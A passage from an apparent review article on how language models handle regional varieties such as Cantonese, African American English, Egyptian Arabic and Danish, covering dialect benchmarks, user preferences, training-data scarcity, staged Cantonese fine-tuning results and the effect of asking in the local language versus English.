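A benchmark that contrasts two regions can lead a model to treat an average difference as a rule. A model that learned C4STYLI's description of Hong Kong slogans as colloquial and inventive might write jokes for every Hong Kong client, even those that need a serious tone, such as a funeral home. A regional label can also obscure differences within the region. According to *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, "Egyptian Arabic" in language technology usually means the speech of educated people in Cairo, only one of the country's five dialect groups. A model could score well on an Egyptian benchmark and still work badly for people in southern Egypt. If they then avoid using their dialect online, developers will have even less of it to train on.

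The best argument for such benchmarks is that it is hard to notice a model defaulting to one variety without another to compare it with. Lyu and colleagues could count the mainland words in answers to prompts in Traditional Chinese only because they had a list pairing each one with a Taiwanese word. The list simplifies how people in Taiwan write, but without it the imbalance might have gone unnoticed.

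Much of the risk comes from how researchers write the labels and use the scores. A test can reduce this risk by accepting several regions for one text, or by recording how common a word is in each place. Smaller categories also help, but they do not fully solve the problem because Sa'idi speakers also differ from one another.

### Do people want a model to use their dialect?

People may want a model to understand their dialect without wanting it to reply in it. The native speakers in *DialectLLM* usually preferred the less dialectal replies. Imitating a dialect can also sound like mockery. In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to rate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's replies to those varieties, and the raters found more stereotyping and condescension in replies to the less prestigious ones.

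Other evidence suggests that people do not want a model to remove their dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and another study in which they wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect. Bui and colleagues cite a survey in which speakers of German dialects wanted language tools that work in those dialects.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also tests models adjusted to write more like the people whose tweets they were continuing. Three native speakers compared the original and adjusted models' continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which was which. They found the adjusted version more natural in 63% of cases and the original in 11%. They also judged the original exaggerated in 35% of cases and the adjusted version exaggerated in 5%. All three raters belonged to the research team,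 so a larger independent group might respond differently.

These findings are compatible because the model has a different role in each. A chatbot answers questions in its own voice, and many users seem content with a fairly standard style. But a program that finishes someone's message is writing in that person's name, so replacing "Imma" with "I'm going to" changes how they sound to their friends.

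## Why do models do worse on some varieties, and what helps?

Models have far less training text in some regional varieties than in others, which is probably an important reason they handle those varieties worse. Training on text by native speakers helps, especially if the model had learned little about the region before. But later training can undo much of the gain, and even strong models lose some accuracy on questions in dialect.

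### Why is there so little text from Hong Kong?

About 85 million people speak Cantonese but write relatively little in it. Nearly all news and other formal writing in Hong Kong is in Written Chinese, which resembles Mandarin, and many people have long regarded written Cantonese as informal or vulgar. Models therefore learn Cantonese mostly from social media, messages and web fiction.

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng and colleagues documented the shortage while collecting text to train two Cantonese models. They found 477,298 different Cantonese documents in 13 years of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but only 31,505 passed their checks for quality and lasting usefulness. Their collection, which also includes Written Chinese and English, had 784 million tokens. A similar project for Taiwan used 35.1 billion, about 45 times as many.

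Written Chinese from Hong Kong is also scarce. In a sample of web documents in Traditional characters from 2025, 49.1% centred on Taiwan and 14.8% on Hong Kong. Hong Kong's share of all such text may be even lower, because Cheng and colleagues selected documents by keyword, and some of the keywords were specific to Hong Kong. Traditional Chinese training data taken from the web will therefore contain much more writing from Taiwan than from Hong Kong, unless developers rebalance it.

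### Where in a model's development do the differences appear?

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for differences between African American English and Standard American English at four stages of a model's development and use. The main test used 1,200 reasoning questions, each in both varieties.

| Stage | What happens | Result for African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | A program splits the text into tokens | 0.07 more tokens per word, measured on tweets |
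| Pre-training | The model learns to predict the next token | Actual next tokens about 43% less probable on average |
| Post-training | Reward models score answers to guide further training | Small differences in both directions |
| Use | The model answers questions | Accuracy about 3 points lower for GPT-5.5 |

Tokenisation can split "buildin'" into three tokens, while "building" is a single token. To test whether this lowers accuracy, Yang made nine models read the questions one character at a time. The accuracy gap grew for five models and shrank for four, so splitting the questions into tokens does not explain the gap. The models had still been trained on text split in the usual way, so the test cannot rule out an effect during training. Some dialects also need fewer tokens than the standard language, as the Indian and Singaporean English texts did, though a rule-based program had produced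 those texts.

For pre-training, Yang compared how the standard and dialect versions of a question would change a model. Training calculates a gradient for each text, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned). On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the gradients for the two versions had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated questions in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters in a standard question had about the same effect as putting it in dialect, with a similarity of 0.36.

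Yang concludes from the gradients that models find dialect harder to learn from than unrelated standard text. But the models are trained to predict words, so the gradients depend heavily on wording, not just meaning. Two versions of a text with different grammar and spelling could produce different gradients even in a model that knew both varieties well. The lower probabilities in the table are more direct evidence that the models are less familiar with the dialect.

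The evidence about reward models is weaker. Yang tested ten, and eight gave the same answer significantly different scores depending on the dialect of the question. Five of the eight favoured the standard version and three favoured the dialect. Developers mainly use these scores to compare answers to the same question, so a higher score for one version of the question would not necessarily teach a model to prefer that variety.

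Yang argues that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. But the study measured only finished models, so it shows where researchers can detect a difference, not where it began.

### Does text by native speakers help?

Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAKULTUR*, tested this remedy for Danish. They asked 63 people to write prompts that require knowledge of Danish culture, such as what to do with a 25-year-old who is single. (Friends traditionally throw cinnamon over them.) The participants then accepted or rejected the answers of three models, all based on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023:

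| Starting model | Danish training | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | Translated instructions | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 chat | Translated instructions | 15.0% |
| Llama 2 base | Native Danish text, then translated instructions | 42.4% |

Adding native Danish text to the base model's training data tripled the share of acceptable answers. Participants usually rejected answers because they were wrong or incomplete, and almost never because the Danish was bad. The models had learned to reply in Danish from the translated instructions, but had learned little about Denmark from them.

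The improvement was larger for everyday life and social norms than for facts about politics or geography. This is encouraging for regional style, which people also tend to learn from examples rather than explicit statements. Still, the best model gave an unacceptable answer more than half the time, and newer models may gain less because they start with more knowledge of Danish.

### What did each stage of Cantonese training change?

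Cheng and colleagues began with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, and adapted them in five stages:

1. In continued pre-training, the models learned to predict the 784 million tokens of collected text. Their average scores on HKCanto-Eval rose by about 2 points for the smaller model and 0.8 points for the larger one.
2. Chat-vector merging taught them to follow instructions without any further training. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the parameters of Alibaba's base model from those of its chat model, then added the difference to their own model.
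3. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated 74,865 examples of tasks such as translation and reasoning in Cantonese.
4. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they learned from pairs of better and worse answers.
5. In reinforcement learning, they wrote several answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct answers in the right language.

These are the average scores on HKCanto-Eval from the second stage onwards:

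| Version | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's chat model | 67.36 | 76.30 |
| After merging | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.80 | 73.16 |

The merged models followed instructions but reasoned largely in Mandarin-based Chinese, as Alibaba's models did. Supervised fine-tuning was meant to change this, but it disrupted their reasoning. A quarter of the smaller model's fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, and the model then skipped reasoning in 64.5% of its answers to a large set of prompts. The larger model reached the length limit in 24.9% of its benchmark answers, usually after repeating phrases such as 但係等等 ("but wait").

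The larger model's score on cultural questions about Hong Kong barely changed, from 70.24 to 69.05, while its score on an English test of general knowledge fell by 23 points.

DPO brought back the smaller model's reasoning and made the larger model less likely to get stuck. But Cheng and colleagues chose pairs in which the better answer was also longer, so the models learned to write more. The benchmark asks for only a single letter, and the share of replies that complied fell from 70% to 10%. The scoring program then missed some correct answers, so the scores after DPO and reinforcement learning are too low by an unknown amount.

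For reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues made the language a condition for a high reward:

reward = language factor × script factor × format check × (0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × other qualities)

The other qualities include signs of step-by-step reasoning and a suitable length. When the target is Cantonese, the language factor is 1 for Cantonese, 0.55 for Chinese that could be either variety and 0.1 for Mandarin-based Chinese. The script factor falls to zero if at least 20% of the characters are Simplified. A correct answer with Mandarin-based wording can therefore earn at most 0.1, while a wrong answer in Cantonese can earn 0.5. If the language score had been added to the others instead, the models could have made up for using the wrong variety by answering correctly.

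The larger model's final score was 73.16, 1.20 points below the merged version and 3.14 below Alibaba's own model. Unlike the merged version, it reasoned in Cantonese, at least on the eight prompts Cheng and colleagues used to check this. It is unclear how much of an advance this is over Alibaba's larger model, because the paper describes that model's reasoning about the same arithmetic problem as Cantonese in one passage and Written Chinese in another.

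The average also hides a loss in what the models knew about Hong Kong. One of its five parts is the English test of general knowledge, on which the final version did better than the merged one. Without that part, the larger model finished 2.4 points below the merged version. On the cultural questions alone, both models gained from the early stages and then lost most or all of the gain:

| Cultural questions | Smaller model | Larger model |
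|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's chat model | 57.94 | 68.65 |
| After merging | 66.67 | 70.24 |
| After reinforcement learning | 58.33 | 65.06 |

The smaller model's early gain of almost nine points suggests that local text helps most when a model starts with less local knowledge, as in the Danish study. The larger model's score rose by only a few questions and fell by only about 14, and formatting problems may account for some of the later losses. Cheng and colleagues ran each of the last three stages only once per model because of limited computing power, so better settings might have preserved more of the gain.

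### Why can't a multiple-choice score show which language a model uses?

In a multiple-choice test, the scoring program looks only for the letter of the chosen option, which is the same in Cantonese, Mandarin and English. The merged models could therefore have the highest scores of all the adapted versions while reasoning in the wrong variety. Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as a polite sentence before the letter.

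Researchers have to examine the text itself to check its language. Cheng and colleagues used a program that distinguishes Cantonese from Written Chinese by its vocabulary and grammar. For example, the merged larger model wrote the formal 現在 for "now" where a Cantonese speaker would say 而家. Such a program can detect the wrong variety, but researchers still need human readers to judge whether a slogan would sound natural or funny to someone in Hong Kong.

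### Can generated text make up for the shortage?

Cheng and colleagues used other models to produce some of the missing Cantonese. Since Hong Kong's news is in Written Chinese, they grouped related articles and had Google's Gemini write comments on each group in Cantonese, in the voice of an invented person. For a group about employers who had failed to pay pension contributions, Gemini wrote as a magician complaining that these companies were making people's hard-earned money disappear.

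This produced 28,478 colloquial comments with local content, but the invented people were much less varied than intended. About 65% of them restored old things for a living, some of them plausible, such as ceramics, and others not, such as old dreams or old time. Another 15% had jobs related to coffee.

Cheng and colleagues still consider the comments useful because they were meant to express local news in Cantonese. However, the team did not train a version without the generated text, so its effect is unknown. For regional style, the risk is that a model trained on such comments learns Gemini's imitation of how Hong Kong people write, including any habits that real writers do not share.

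Cheng and colleagues plan to use their own models to generate more Cantonese for the next version. This would give them more examples of reasoning in Cantonese, which hardly exist, but it could also pass on the current models' mistakes.

### Is it better to ask in the local language or in English?

Users can't retrain a model, but they can choose the language of their question. The local language worked better in *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, written in 14 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search answered 44.48% of the questions correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English translation.

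Lin and colleagues suggest that translation loses cultural nuances. A simpler explanation is that it removes a clue to the location. The researchers deliberately left many places unnamed, so a question in Serbian suggests Serbia, while its English translation could be about anywhere. The language of the question may also affect which web pages the model finds. Search helped Gemini, which scored 37.89% on the original questions without it, but Alibaba's models gained little or nothing from search.

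*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) removes this difference by naming the country in its local questions. The study tested about 80 models in 13 languages and tried to separate two effects: a model may understand English better in general, but recall local facts better in the language in which it learned them.

They estimated each model's ability with a formula from educational testing, in which *e* is about 2.718:

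probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

They then compared the models' ability in the local language and in English, separately for general questions and questions about the local culture. On general questions, the models were always better in English, by 0.79 on average. With a gap of that size, a model that had a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have a 51% chance in the local language. The gap was largest for Telugu and Nepali, which have the least text of the languages tested, and smaller for languages such as French and Chinese.

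On local questions, models did better in Chinese than in English by 0.48 and in French by 0.42, but for most other languages they did about as well or better in English. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the local language helps with local knowledge by subtracting the difference on general questions from the difference on local ones. For Chinese, this gives 0.48 − (−0.44), or 0.92. The result was positive in 98% of model-language combinations.

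Translation could explain part of this result. The general questions were first written in English, and the local ones in the local language. If models do better with original wording than with translations, they will score higher in English on general questions and in the local language on local ones, even if they recall facts equally well in both. Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions, which should reduce the problem, but even a good translation can be less like a model's training text than the original. A fairer test would also include general questions first written in the local language.

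Zhang and colleagues also examined five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five did better on local questions in their own language than in English. Compared with general-purpose models, the estimated advantage for local knowledge was larger in the Greek and Polish models but slightly smaller in the Persian and Arabic ones. Adaptation may therefore improve a model's command of a language without adding much knowledge of the culture.

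With a strong model, the local language is a reasonable first choice for questions about local life, but it can be a poor choice for other tasks. Cheng and colleagues gave their larger model the same mathematics problems in English and in machine-translated Cantonese, and it solved 63.1% in English and 38.4% in Cantonese. They tested the model before the main part of its reinforcement learning, so the final version may do better.

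### Do stronger models close the gap by themselves?

Cheng and colleagues claim that the largest models score near the maximum on many country-specific tests, but neither of the two studies they cite for this is about Cantonese. One follows models' progress in Belarusian. The other, *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026), covers regional knowledge within France, including local vocabulary and expressions.

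The overall results in *CARTE* are less encouraging. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues tested 35 models on 3,132 questions and found that accuracy varied by French region and model size. On about 30% of the questions, fewer than 40% of the open models were right. But 32 of the 35 models were open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so these findings provide little evidence on whether the largest models are near maximum accuracy.

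Stronger models do better on questions about local knowledge. Alibaba's larger Qwen3 model scored 68.65 on HKCanto-Eval's cultural questions without extra Cantonese training, higher than any version of the smaller model that had that training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most local questions better in the local language than in English, unlike many weaker models.

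A higher score does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between varieties, though. These are some of Yang's results when the models reasoned before answering:

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 points |

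GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of these models in both Standard American English and African American English, but its accuracy gap between the two was twice that of the much smaller Qwen3 8B. It made about a third more mistakes in African American English, compared with 13% more for Llama 3.1 8B. The study reports no human scores, so some of the difference may come from questions that became less clear when rewritten in dialect.

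Many organisations need to run a model on their own computers, so they cannot use the largest ones. A Hong Kong office with enough computing power would probably get better local knowledge from Alibaba's unmodified larger model than from the adapted smaller one. If it also needs replies in Cantonese, it would have to read some from each model before choosing.
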